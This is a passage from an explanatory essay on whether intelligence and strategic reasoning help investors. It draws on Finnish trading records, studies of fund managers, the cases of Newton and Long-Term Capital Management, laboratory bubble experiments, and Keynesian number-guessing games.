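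**Picking shares.** This gain depends on other people doing worse, so competition shrinks it, though not to nothing, as Grossman and Stiglitz showed.

The top scorers paid less to trade. They placed their market orders when the gap between buying and selling prices was unusually narrow, which saved them about 0.02% on purchases and 0.04% on sales compared with below-average scorers. Their advantage was larger with limit orders, which set a price in advance and wait for someone to accept it. The risk is that the person who accepts is better informed. By the end of the day, the top scorers' limit orders had done about 0.1% better than those of the below-average group, apparently because better-informed traders took advantage of them less often. Most of this saving came at the expense of the traders on the other side.

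Practice may help with trading costs even more than intelligence does. The most active traders had a larger advantage on limit orders than the top scorers did. But of test score, trading experience and wealth, only the test score reliably predicted who would pick better shares.

A household with modest savings probably gains most from returns that don't require beating other investors. Choosing shares like a top scorer was worth about 0.5% a year, while holding the index that limited Nokia's weight returned 12.4% a year.

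### Fund managers and their colleges

Professional fund managers compete mostly with other able people, so comparing them is a harder test of whether extra intelligence still helps. The economists Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison compared managers of American funds that invested in growing companies between 1988 and 1994. They didn't have the managers' own test scores, so they used the average score at each manager's college on the SAT, a university admissions test. *Are Some Mutual Fund Managers Better than Others?* (1997), NBER's summary of their working paper, reports that they would expect a manager from Princeton to get returns 0.6 percentage points a year higher than one from the University of Florida, whose average score was close to the middle of the sample.

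That would leave an investor with about 18% more money after 30 years, if the other fund returned 7% a year. But if luck moves a fund's annual return up or down by 5 percentage points in a typical year, it would take about 280 years of results to show convincingly that a single manager had a 0.6-point advantage. Researchers can detect an advantage that small only by comparing many managers.

Fund costs, investment style and the disappearance of failed funds from the records did not explain the difference between managers from different colleges, but they did explain most of the apparent advantages of younger managers and those with business degrees. Chevalier and Ellison warn that graduates of selective colleges may work for firms with better support staff or stronger rewards for effort. Such colleges also provide useful friends, including people who run companies that a fund might buy. These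 advantages would exaggerate the effect of intelligence. Using a college's average score could also hide some of the effect, because it gives a brilliant graduate of an ordinary college the same score as everyone else there.

Hedge funds, which are open mainly to institutions and wealthy people, show a similar pattern. The trade publication Investment Executive describes a study by Haitao Li and Xiaoyan Zhang of just over 1,000 hedge funds from 1994 to 2003. Funds whose managers came from colleges with higher average SAT scores did better and took less risk. The article suggests that the way mutual fund managers are paid may hide some of their skill. They usually earn more as their funds grow, so they may let a fund become too big to manage profitably. Neither study shows that a clever manager is worth hiring. The NBER summary notes that the average mutual fund had trailed the market after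 expenses for most of the previous decade, so a manager with a small advantage over colleagues might still do worse than a cheap index fund.

### What investors think other investors think

An investor who judges companies perfectly can still lose money for months if everyone else is wrong. Short-term trading therefore depends partly on predicting other people, as in Keynes's newspaper contest. In *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs*, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan (2024) studied how investors make these predictions, using more than 12,000 survey replies from wealthy Americans and professional investors between 2001 and 2023.

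Most respondents thought that others were getting it wrong. Among the individuals, 59% agreed that many people were too excited about the stock market, and 62% agreed that many were too pessimistic. Some must have agreed with both, and the questions were rather ambiguous because they also covered whether respondents had to be careful not to be influenced. A clearer finding is that about a third expected a substantial fall eventually but advised staying heavily invested for now, because prices would probably rise first. About another third expected an eventual rise but advised holding fewer shares for now. The professionals' answers were much the same.

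An investor who acted on these forecasts would have lost money. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan tested a strategy that bet on or against the market each month according to the average respondent's forecast for the next month. Its Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of returns) was −0.29. The opposite bets would have made money, before trading costs.

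To explain such forecasts, the researchers built a model based on level-k reasoning, in which each person assumes that everyone else reasons one step less. Speculators in the model buy overpriced shares because they expect simpler investors to push the price higher still, but the people they trade against have already thought of this. As speculators reason through more steps, overpricing shrinks and the price approaches its fundamental value, which is what the asset's expected future payments are worth. More reasoning helps here because the speculators underestimate their rivals, whereas someone can fail at a guessing game by overestimating how cleverly ordinary players reason.

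The survey did not measure intelligence, so it cannot show whether more intelligent respondents forecast better. *Who is on the Other Side of Your Trade?* (2026), from Purdue's Daniels School, concludes that many households that try to exploit other people's errors are handing profits to better-informed traders. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers could not match respondents to their own trades. They could show only that large investors' positions in stock index futures (contracts that pay according to the level of the market) tended to follow the survey's short-term forecasts.

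Investors also disagree about what to do when others are optimistic. Egan, Merkle and Weber (2014), in *Second-order Beliefs and the Individual Investor*, found that people who thought others expected higher returns put more of their own money into shares, even after controlling for their own expectations. Their beliefs about others were often inaccurate. But in a randomized experiment by Gorodnichenko and Yin, investors who came to believe that others were more optimistic put less into shares, perhaps because they took that optimism as a sign that prices were already too high.

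### Newton and Long-Term Capital Management

Isaac Newton lost a large part of his fortune in the South Sea Bubble of 1720, and people who doubt that intelligence helps in markets often mention him. *Isaac Newton and the perils of the financial South Sea* (Odlyzko, 2020) reconstructs what happened from surviving documents. The South Sea Company held government debt and had a monopoly on British trade with parts of the Americas. In 1720 it set out to take over most of the national debt, and its shares soared.

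Newton was 77 and had run the Royal Mint for two decades. He was worth a little over £30,000, perhaps £30 million in today's money, with slightly less than half in South Sea shares. On 19 and 23 April 1720 he gave orders to sell 100 shares, probably all or nearly all he had, for a profit of about £20,000. The price then climbed much higher. In June he bought back in near the top, and he kept buying until almost everything he owned was in the company. The price collapsed in September, and by the middle of 1721 he had about £20,000 left.

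Newton was £10,000 poorer than before the bubble, and £30,000 poorer than if he had stayed out after April. He was not ruined, and his estate was worth about £30,000 again when he died in 1727. The famous remark that he could not calculate "the madness of people" may not be genuine. The University of Oxford's *Newton and the South Sea Bubble* repeats it only as something he supposedly said. He did write in a letter, "I lost very much by the South Sea company".

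Odlyzko estimates that 80% to 90% of British investors bought into the scheme, so Newton did what most of them did. That is no sign that his intelligence made him a worse investor, though the story is supposed to prove that genius is useless in a mania, or even that it makes people overconfident. The error was also fairly easy to find for someone who thought about it. In April the writer Archibald Hutcheson published a refutation of the company's misleading arithmetic. Thomas Guy started selling in the same week as Newton, never bought back in, and used the profits to found Guy's Hospital in London.

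The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that opened in 1994, included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on valuing options. The fund looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices and bet that the difference would shrink. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets bigger. It earned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. By the start of 1998 it had about $25 of assets for every dollar of its own money.

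In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and investors around the world rushed to buy the safest bonds. The price differences grew instead of shrinking. Other firms that had copied the fund's bets sold at the same time, which made its losses worse. The fund lost more than $4 billion in a few months. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

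The fund's heavy borrowing would have been dangerous for anyone. With $25 of assets for each dollar of its own, a fund loses everything if its assets fall by 4%. Critics take the collapse as proof that brilliant theorists trust their models too much, and that may be true of these theorists. But someone judging the fund at the end of 1996 would have reached the opposite conclusion and called it the best example of how valuable brilliance is.

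We can't measure how much intelligence helps investors from either case, because people remember both for combining brilliance with disaster. We would need to compare how often brilliant and ordinary investors fail. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 brilliant investors lose a fortune, compared with 10% of 100,000 ordinary ones. If historians write about every brilliant failure but only one ordinary failure in a thousand, readers will hear of 50 brilliant losers and 10 ordinary ones, even though brilliance halves the risk. Of Dollars and Data's *Are Smarter People Better Investors?* makes the same objection to arguing from examples and uses the Finnish data instead. The objection applies equally to success stories, such as that of the mathematician James Simons, who made billions with a hedge fund run by scientists.

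The two cases prove that exceptionally intelligent people can still lose huge sums. They also suggest possible causes to look for in larger groups, such as borrowing too much or following a crowd. Researchers can use the Finnish records to check whether clever people are especially likely to follow a crowd late, as Newton did. High scorers led the buying of technology shares earlier in the boom, and the late buyers were mostly men with below-average scores.

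## Laboratory markets: when analysis and reading others help or hurt

People who buy late in a boom may have misjudged the companies or the other buyers, and we can't tell which from the Finnish trading records. Researchers can separate the two mistakes in a laboratory market, because they set each share's value and can test people's abilities before trading starts. They have found little evidence that analytical ability ever hurts a trader, but skill at reading other people helps some traders make money and causes others to lose it.

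### A share that is worth less every period

Many of these experiments follow a design that the economists Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published in 1988. A typical market lasts 15 periods. At the end of each period, every share pays its owner 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of money, with equal chances, so the average payment is 24. After the last payment the share is worthless. Its fundamental value is therefore

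24 × number of payments still to come

which starts at 360 and falls by 24 a period.

The participants have all this information, but the price rarely follows the fundamental value. The price usually starts near or below that value, rises for several periods while the value is falling, and then crashes. Suppose someone pays 400 for a share with five payments left. Those payments will be worth 120 on average, so the seller gains 280 at the buyer's expense. Trading only moves money between the participants, because the total of the payments doesn't depend on the price.

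### Testing people before they trade

In *Mental Capabilities, Heterogeneous Trading Behaviour and Performance in an Experimental Asset Market*, Hefti, Heinke and Schneider (2025) used this design to compare two abilities. They tested 256 people, aged about 23 on average, at the University of Zurich, then divided them into 16 markets of 16 traders.

The researchers measured analytical ability with visual pattern puzzles from a standard intelligence test, timed mathematical word problems, and the game of Nim. In Nim, two players take turns removing stones from rows, and whoever takes the last stone wins, so playing well requires reasoning backwards from the end. Performance on pattern puzzles is closely related to general intelligence, so the combined score is a reasonable stand-in for it.

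The researchers measured mentalizing with two tests used in most of these studies. In the eyes test, people see photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In the moving-shapes test, they watch a film of geometric shapes that move as if they were people interacting. The film stops every five seconds, and they predict whether two of the shapes will move closer together or further apart. People who can come up with a sensible story about what the shapes are trying to do should predict their movements better.

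The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.099, so a person's score on one was almost no help in guessing their score on the other. Hefti and colleagues split people into high and low scorers at the middle of each scale, which gave four groups.

### Who bought and who sold

Hefti and colleagues suggest that each ability makes people more sensitive to a different kind of news. Analytically able people respond more when the fundamental value falls. People who are good at mentalizing respond more to the price, because it reflects what other traders are doing. In the simplest version of the theory,

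shift in a trader's valuation = *a* × (change in fundamental value) + *b* × (latest change in price)

where *a* is larger for people with high analytical ability and *b* is larger for people who are good at mentalizing. In a computer simulation, the researchers set *a* at 0.95 for high ability and 0.05 for low, and *b* at 0.60 for high and 0.45 for low. The table applies those numbers to two invented situations. The fundamental value falls by 24 in both.

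| Group | Shift in valuation when the price has risen by 30 | Shift when the price has fallen by 60 |
|---|---|---|
| High on both | −4.8 | −58.8 |
| High only in analysis | −9.3 | −49.8 |
| High only in mentalizing | +16.8 | −37.2 |
| Low on both | +12.3 | −28.2 |

Shares tend to go to the people who value them most. While the price is rising, people high only in mentalizing should buy, and people high only in analysis should sell. Once the price is falling, everyone values the share less. People high in both abilities cut their valuations most and should sell, while people low in both cut theirs least and should buy.

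The participants traded much as the theory predicts. The next table shows the average number of shares each group bought (+) or sold (−) per period, before and after the price peaked in each market. It also compares the groups' earnings with those of people low on both abilities, in hundredths of a Swiss franc.

| Group | Shares per period before the peak | Shares per period after the peak | Trading gain compared with low on both | Total income compared with low on both |
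|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | no clear change | −0.11 | +448 | +189 |
| High only in analysis | −0.21 | no clear change | +137 (not significant) | +31 (not significant) |
| High only in mentalizing | +0.18 | no clear change | −350 | −169 (*p* = .083) |
| Low on both | no clear change | +0.05 | – | – |

The price peaked around period 7 on average, but the gap between price and fundamental value kept growing until period 11 or 12. People high on both abilities held their shares through the rise and sold heavily when the gap was widest. People high only in mentalizing bought most of those shares. They had followed the rising price without taking enough account of how little the shares would still pay, and they sold only after the price had collapsed. People high only in analysis noticed the falling value and sold early, so they avoided the crash but missed the profit they could have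 made by waiting. People low on both abilities mostly avoided bad trades during the rise, then bought slowly on the way down, sometimes still at too high a price.

Since one trader's gain is another's loss, the trading gains in each market add up to zero. If the four groups were equally large, people high in both analysis and mentalizing would have gained about 390 each, and people high only in analysis about 80. People low in both would have lost about 60 each, and people high only in mentalizing would have lost about 410. The differences in total income are smaller because people who overpaid for shares still collected the payments on them.

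Higher analytical ability went with larger trading gains whether people were good or bad at mentalizing. The advantage was 798 among those who were good at it and 137 among those who were bad at it, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. Better mentalizing went with gains that were 311 higher among the analytically able but 350 lower among the others. Because these opposite effects nearly cancel, a researcher who ignored analytical ability might conclude that mentalizing doesn't matter in markets.

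The evidence that mentalizing without analysis leads to losses is fairly strong (*p* = .003), but the evidence that it adds to a good analyst's profits is weaker (*p* = .086). The explanation is also better supported for analysis than for mentalizing. People high only in analysis clearly differed from people high only in mentalizing in how they responded to the falling value (*p* = .0002), but the difference in their responses to the price was less certain (*p* = .092).

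Although some differences between the four groups are clear, group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trading gains and 1% of the variation in total income. Luck and other traits could explain much of the rest. Because everyone above the middle of a scale counts as "high", the comparison can't show whether the benefit of analytical ability levels off among the highest scorers.

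### How a bubble forms and bursts

The simulation suggests how a mix of traders who all have the same information could still create a bubble. A small rise in price leads traders high only in mentalizing to buy, which pushes the price up further. Their valuations rise by less than the price does, so each increase is smaller than the last. As the rise slows, the falling fundamental value matters more to traders high in both abilities. They begin to sell, and the price starts to fall.

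When Hefti and colleagues put more analytically able traders into the simulated market, the bubble was smaller. When they put in more traders who were good at mentalizing, the bubble was bigger and the crash was sharper. They chose the simulation's numbers themselves, so the simulation shows that the explanation could work but not that it is correct.

*Cognitive Bubbles* (Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech, 2015) tested the effect of traders' ability with real people. The researchers gave 352 people in Berlin a set of reasoning tasks, then invited the top and bottom 30% back to trade in separate markets of seven. All six markets of low scorers produced a bubble and a crash, while none of the nine markets of high scorers did. The average gap between the price and the fundamental value was 70% of the average fundamental value among low scorers and 8% among high scorers.

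One of the tasks was a race to 60, in which the participant and a computer take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total. Whoever reaches 60 first wins. A participant who reaches 49 can always win, because the computer's next move must bring the total to between 50 and 59, and the participant can reach 60 from any of those. By the same reasoning, 38, 27, 16 and 5 are also winning positions.

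Traders can use similar reasoning to work out what a share is worth. In the last period of the Zurich market, a share would pay 24 on average, so no sensible trader would pay much more than that for it. A buyer one period earlier would receive 24 on average and could then expect to resell the share for no more than about 24, so it would be worth about 48 to them. Repeating this calculation back to the first period gives a value of 360.

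This argument works only if the other traders reason the same way. If they are confused, a clever trader may do better by holding an overpriced share and selling it to one of them later, as people high on both abilities did in Zurich. In the Berlin markets made up of high scorers, nobody could profit much from other people's confusion. In three of those markets, the researchers didn't tell participants that the others had also scored well, but no bubble formed either.

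Low scorers mostly forecast that the latest price would continue, whereas high scorers forecast from the start that it would decline. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that laboratory bubbles come from confusion about the experiment, and they doubt that these bubbles have much to do with real ones. Other experimenters have made bubbles smaller by describing the share as stock in a gold mine that is running out, which makes the falling value easier to understand. Critics reply that features of that experiment may have drawn people's attention to the right price without making them less confused. Hefti and colleagues mention that professionals also produce bubbles in this kind of market, so students' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

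Prices in the Berlin markets were more accurate when the whole group of traders had high scores. Because these markets never mixed high and low scorers, we can't tell from them how much one person gains by being cleverer than the rest.

### Bubbles and the brain

*In the Mind of the Market* (De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) looked for a link in the brain between mentalizing and overpaying. The researchers scanned 21 people trading in replays of six earlier markets, three with bubbles and three without. The participants could buy and sell at the recorded prices but could not change them. Those who were more willing to buy above the fundamental value earned less, but only in the bubble markets.

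The researchers focused on a region near the front of the brain that is active when people think about what others intend. In bubble markets, activity there followed the value of a person's holdings more closely than in the other markets. The effect was stronger in people who scored higher on the eyes test, with a correlation of 0.57. But only 14 people took the test, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.85.

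The evidence that mentalizing causes people to overpay is therefore indirect. De Martino and colleagues linked scores on the eyes test to brain activity, not to losses, and that activity had almost no correlation with people's willingness to overpay. Their theory fits better with a second analysis, in which they measured how strongly the same region responded when buy and sell orders began arriving at an uneven rate, which can be a sign that some traders know or are planning something. People with stronger responses during bubbles were more willing to overpay (a correlation of 0.68). This suggests that some people see meaning in a burst of orders and buy because of it, but 21 people are too few to confirm that.

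### Reading traders who know more

Traders in the 15-period market learn nothing about the payments from a rising price, because they already know the chances of each payment. They learn only what other people are willing to pay. Working out what others are thinking should be more useful when some traders know things that the rest don't, because the rest can infer some of that information from their orders.

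In *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"* (2010), Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts showed people laboratory markets that included insiders, who had private information. Participants who scored higher on two mentalizing tests were better at predicting how the price would change.

In *What Makes a Good Trader?* (2018), Corgnet, Desantis and Porter found that three abilities affected how well people traded: mentalizing, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and cognitive reflection (the tendency to check a tempting first answer). In a well-known question that tests cognitive reflection, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

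Mentalizing and cognitive reflection helped traders more together than separately. A trader with good mentalizing skills may recognise that an order probably comes from someone well informed, but this is useful only if the trader can work out what the order implies about the share's value. Traders with both skills also did best in Zurich, although mentalizing helps for different reasons in the two markets. In a market with insiders, an uninformed trader can learn what the share is worth from other people's orders, whereas traders in the Zurich markets could learn only when to sell.

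### Forecasting from the sidelines

The work on trader intuition tested only 43 people in its behavioural experiment and found no clear benefit from reasoning ability. *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2021) extended that work. It had 125 people watch 60 recorded markets each and estimate what the share was really worth.

The share in each recorded market was worth 50, 240 or 490, and some or all of the original traders had received clues about its value, such as that it was not 50. Forecasters watched for 30 seconds and then gave a probability for each value. Some saw only a finished price chart, and others saw a moving replay that included the offers to buy and sell. The researchers measured mispricing as the average gap between the price and the true value, which was 48 in the half of the markets with low mispricing and 212 in the other half.

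When mispricing was low, each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence reduced the average forecasting error by about 3.3 points (*p* = .038). When mispricing was high, the reduction was only 0.4 points and not significant (*p* = .815). One plausible reason is that a clever forecaster can extract less information from a misleading price than from an accurate one. However, the difference between the two reductions is not statistically significant (*p* is about .17), so the experiment doesn't establish that intelligence helps more when prices are accurate. High mispricing added about 138 points to the error, far more than differences in ability did.

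The results for mentalizing, which the researchers measured with the moving-shapes test, also depended on the display. With the richest display, each additional standard deviation in mentalizing score reduced the error by 5.6 points when mispricing was low (*p* = .042) but increased it by 6.5 points when mispricing was high (*p* = .064). Corgnet and colleagues suggest that people who are good at seeing intentions in movement also see them in meaningless trends.

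The evidence that the ability became a handicap here is weak. Only 31 or 32 people saw each version of the display, and collecting 60 forecasts from each person doesn't make up for having so few people. The *p*-value also depends on how the researchers define mispricing. It falls to .049 when they use only the last few trades in each market, and rises to .242 when they separate the markets by the share's true value. The result isn't significant at the 5% level once they correct for running four main tests, even though they use one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. The evidence is firmer that the effect of mentalizing depends on the combination of mispricing and display (*p* is about .01), but that pattern could also occur if mentalizing went from helpful to useless rather than to harmful.

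The two mentalizing tests may also measure different abilities, as recognizing a worried expression is not obviously related to guessing where a triangle will go next. When the researchers replaced the moving-shapes test with the eyes test, the effects of mentalizing disappeared. Among the forecasters, scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (−0.02 for a short version of the eyes test and −0.09 for a longer one). This is also a reason to be cautious about the Zurich results, which average the two tests, although Hefti and colleagues report that the tests did group together in their own data.

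A different trait predicted success when prices were misleading. People who described themselves as more manipulative, for instance by agreeing they would pretend to like someone to get favours, made smaller errors in those markets (*p* = .011). This was the only one of the four main results that remained significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. Perhaps these people were quicker to suspect that other traders were trying to mislead them.

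### Professional traders

Professionals might use these abilities differently, since they have experience and chose to trade for a living. *Strategic Sophistication and Trading Profits* (Angrisani, Cipriani and Guarino, 2022), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared 56 professional traders and portfolio managers in London with 56 students. Participants traded shares in groups of eight for ten periods. Each share paid either 50 or 150 each period, and six traders received a correct clue about the next payment while the other two received a wrong one. Afterwards everyone took a difficult pattern-puzzle test and played a game in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average guess won.

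Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzle test finished with about 8% to 9% higher earnings. Among professionals, the test did not reliably predict profits, but the guessing game did. Those who guessed 10 points lower, which the researchers treat as a sign of deeper strategic reasoning, earned about 4% more. Their extra profit came from buying and selling at better prices, not from collecting higher payments on shares, so they seem to have been better at anticipating other traders than at predicting the payments.

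Angrisani and colleagues conclude that intelligence matters for students and strategic reasoning for professionals, but their figures don't show such a sharp contrast. After they adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex, confidence and attitude to risk, each additional standard deviation on the puzzle test went with about 72 more units of profit per period for students and 46 for professionals. These estimates are so imprecise that the true figures could easily be equal. In the same analysis, a guess 10 points lower went with about 29 more units for students and 32 for professionals. With only 56 people in each group, the study can't rule out that intelligence helps professionals too.

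The guessing game also tests more than one ability, because players have to reason through the game and judge how far their opponents will reason. To remove the need to judge opponents, the researchers added a version in which each person played only against themselves. About the same number solved it in each group, 11 professionals and 10 students. But the professionals had guessed much lower in the ordinary game, 22.6 on average compared with 37.6, perhaps only because they expected one another to reason further.

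The eyes test, a purer measure of mentalizing, predicted earnings less well. Among the 36 professionals who later took it, scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with earnings (*p* = .290). A modest benefit could easily go undetected in a sample this small, and the test may have little to do with reading a market.

### Students, small stakes and ordinary shares

Participants in the Zurich markets all had the same information about the share, so none could profit from a well-connected friend or a private tip, as the high-scoring Finnish investors may have done. The researchers also measured participants' abilities before trading began. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can draw different conclusions from the same facts and that these differences can affect their profits.

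But the researchers could not assign abilities at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In Zurich, men scored an average of 63 on the analytical tasks and women 54. The comparison of earnings adjusts for attitudes to risk but not for sex. Among the forecasters that Corgnet and colleagues tested, men made smaller errors than women with the same test scores. Some of the apparent benefit of analytical ability could come from whatever causes that difference, such as greater familiarity with markets.

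The small stakes mainly make it hard to judge how large the effects are. A person high on both abilities earned only about 1.90 francs more than someone low on both, in a market that paid less than 30 francs on average. Some people may not have tried hard for so little money, and they might have avoided simple mistakes if their savings had depended on it. The London professionals played for more, earning an average of £235 in the trading game compared with £23 for students. But they also differed from the students in age and experience, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of money.

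Most participants were also new to this kind of market. In Berlin, when the same low scorers traded in a second and third market, their bubbles became somewhat smaller, so practice may correct part of the mistake. But the forecasters did not improve over 60 markets, even though they learned the right answer after each one. Traders in real markets can also respond to losses by quitting or switching to an index fund, which these participants could not do, so the traders who remain may have a different mix of abilities from a random group of students.

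The biggest limitation of the results is probably the unusual share, whose fundamental value falls on a fixed schedule. Once the price is above that value, any further rise makes the share more overpriced, so anyone who buys because the price is rising will pay too much. Hefti and colleagues' theory does not predict regular large bubbles when the fundamental value stays constant, and differences in analytical ability would hardly matter in such a market. With an ordinary company, the price may be rising because informed investors have discovered that it is worth more. A good analyst and someone good only at mentalizing would then both buy, the analyst because the higher price is evidence of a higher value and the mentalizer because other people are enthusiastic.

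## Number-guessing games and the danger of out-thinking the crowd

In the newspaper contest that Keynes described in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), readers picked the six prettiest faces from 100 photographs. The prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the readers' average preference. Picking your own favourites was therefore a mistake if other people had different tastes. The other readers knew this too, so a careful reader had to guess what people would expect others to pick. Keynes called this the third degree of reasoning, and believed that some people practised "the fourth, fifth, and higher degrees".

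Keynes used the contest to explain the stock market. He thought that professional investors were less interested in what a company was worth than in what other investors would soon pay for it. The economist Richard Thaler, writing in Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'*, thinks this description still fits. Some fund managers look for cheap shares and others for fast-growing companies, but they all want shares that other investors will come to value more highly within a few years at most, and often within months.

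A reader who reasons to the fifth degree may be predicting a crowd much cleverer than the real one, in which case intelligence could be a handicap. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because we can't work out from a list of faces how far the reader reasoned.

### From faces to numbers

Economists replaced the faces with numbers so they could see how players reason. In the number-guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If three people guess 20, 30 and 40, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the person who guessed 20 wins.

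Each further step of reasoning leads to a lower number because the target is two-thirds of the average. If the target were the average itself, a player who expected random guesses would guess 50, and so would a player who expected everyone else to guess 50.

In the level-k model, a level-0 player guesses at random, so a crowd of such players averages 50. A level-1 player expects that crowd and guesses 33, which is two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22. A level-3 player expects 22 and guesses 15. In general,

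guess at level *k* = 50 × (2/3)^*k*

The guesses fall below 1 at level 10 and keep getting closer to 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing their own guess, so 0 is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. If everyone guessed 3, for example, each player would want to switch to 2.

You can also reach 0 without starting from random guesses. The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than 67, and it never makes sense to guess higher. If all the players realise this, nobody guesses above 67, so the target can't be more than 44. Repeating the argument rules out every number except 0. But each repetition assumes that everyone has followed the argument that far and is confident that everyone else has too.

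Suppose a large crowd averages 36, so the target is 24. A perfect reasoner who assumes everyone else is also a perfect reasoner says 0 and misses by 24. Someone who reasons only one step says 33 and misses by 9. A level-2 player says 22 and misses by 2. A level-3 player says 15 and misses by 9, so reasoning one step too far is about as bad here as stopping one step too early. Saying 0 is hardly better than saying 50 without thinking, which misses by 26.

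The perfect reasoner's logic is sound, since 0 would be correct in a crowd of perfect reasoners, but it relies on a wrong assumption about the other players. A perfect reasoner who knew how the crowd would guess would say 24, and nobody could tell from that number alone how far that player could reason.

### The first experiments

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reported the first experiments on the game. In one version, 67 people in groups of 15 to 18 tried to guess two-thirds of the average, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks (about $13). First-round guesses averaged 36.7, so the best guess was about 25. In another version, 48 people tried to guess half the average. Their first-round guesses averaged 27, so the best guess was about 13.5. Nobody in either version chose 0 in the first round, and only 6% chose a number below 10.

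Almost half of the first guesses were close to what a level-1 or level-2 player would guess, and at most about 10% were at level 3 or beyond. The best guess was within the range that Nagel counted as level 2, so anyone who reasoned much further was at a disadvantage.

The groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. In the two-thirds version, the averages of the four groups had fallen to between 3 and 17 by the last round. The most common guess still reflected about two steps of reasoning, but people now started from the previous round's average instead of 50. A player could therefore keep up with the crowd without reasoning any further than before.

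A guess near 0 can be a bad one even when most of the group guesses near 0. In one group where the target was half the average, at least half the players guessed 0.57 or lower in the last round, but a few high guesses pulled the average up to 13, so the target was 6.5. People sometimes guess 100 out of frustration or in the hope of dragging the average up.

### Newspaper readers

Thaler has run the game twice with readers of the *Financial Times*. In 1997, when the prize was two business-class air tickets, 1,382 people entered. They guessed 18.9 on average, and the winning guess was 13. In 2015 the prize was a travel bag and a signed book. The 583 people who entered guessed 17.3 on average, and the winning guess was 12.

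Many readers guessed 0 or 1, apparently because they expected everyone else to be as clever as they were. Many others guessed 22, and some pranksters guessed 99 or 100. The table shows how far players at different levels would have missed the target, both in the 1997 contest and in the invented crowd that averages 36.

| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Miss when the crowd averages 36 | Miss in the 1997 contest |
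|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 26 | 37 |
| 1 | 33 | 9 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 17 | 6 |
| No limit | 0 | 24 | 13 |

The best number of steps depends on how far the crowd reasons. The newspaper's readers reasoned further than Nagel's players, perhaps because they had more time or because the contest attracted people who like puzzles. As a result, a guess of 0 came closer to winning than a guess of 33.

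Bosch-Domenech, Garcia-Montalvo and colleagues (2002), in *One, two, (three), infinity*, analysed comments that newspaper readers sent in with their guesses. Almost half of the readers who commented had worked out that 0 was the equilibrium, but 80% of those chose another number because they expected other people not to choose 0. Most of them guessed below 10. If the target was similar to the one in the *Financial Times*, they were right to guess above 0 but still guessed too low, because they overestimated how far other people would reason. Readers who send in comments have probably thought about the game more than most, so these percentages may not apply to all readers.

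### Two players, economists and chess players

Someone may guess a number above 0 because they doubt that others will work out the equilibrium, or because they haven't worked it out themselves. *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) introduced a version of the game in which doubts about other people shouldn't matter. With only two players, the average is the midpoint between their guesses, and two-thirds of it is always closer to the lower one. So the lower guess always wins, and a player who guesses 0 can at worst tie with an opponent who also guesses 0.

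Few people see this at first. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (2007), Grosskopf and Nagel had 132 first-year students in Barcelona play the two-person game. Only 13 chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. So when players in larger groups avoid 0, it seems unlikely that most of them have found the equilibrium and doubt that others will.

The students played ten rounds against the same opponent. By the last round, 74% of those who saw their opponent's guess each time chose 0, compared with 26% of those who found out only whether they had won and 25% of those who found out nothing. Most of the students who saw their opponents' guesses raised their own when they moved on to a larger group, as they should if they expected some of the group not to guess 0. But another set of students, who played in the large group first, also raised their guesses when they switched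 to pairs, where a higher guess could only hurt their chances of winning.

Economists who study game theory learn that 0 is the equilibrium, which might make them especially likely to out-think the crowd. The *Financial Times* contests can't show whether it does, because Thaler doesn't report the professions of the readers who guessed 0. When economic researchers at conferences played the two-person game, they also chose numbers significantly above 0, making the opposite mistake despite their training. Perhaps some of them remembered that 0 loses in large groups and didn't notice that this game was different.

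Chess players have a lot of practice at predicting an opponent's play several moves ahead. About 6,000 of them entered the contest that the chess news site ChessBase describes in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*. Their average guess was 32.2, so the target was 21.5, much like the results in Nagel's experiments. Most of the players guessed far from the equilibrium despite their skill at chess.

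Chess players have also tried the centipede game, in which two people take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Reasoning backwards from the end suggests that the first player should claim at once, although someone who expects the opponent to pass can earn more by passing too. In an experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, 69% of the chess players who moved first claimed at once, including every grandmaster. But when Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff closely replicated the experiment, only 4% did, and none of them were grandmasters, so expert reasoners don't reliably act on backward reasoning when they play against people.

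### Lower guesses and better guesses

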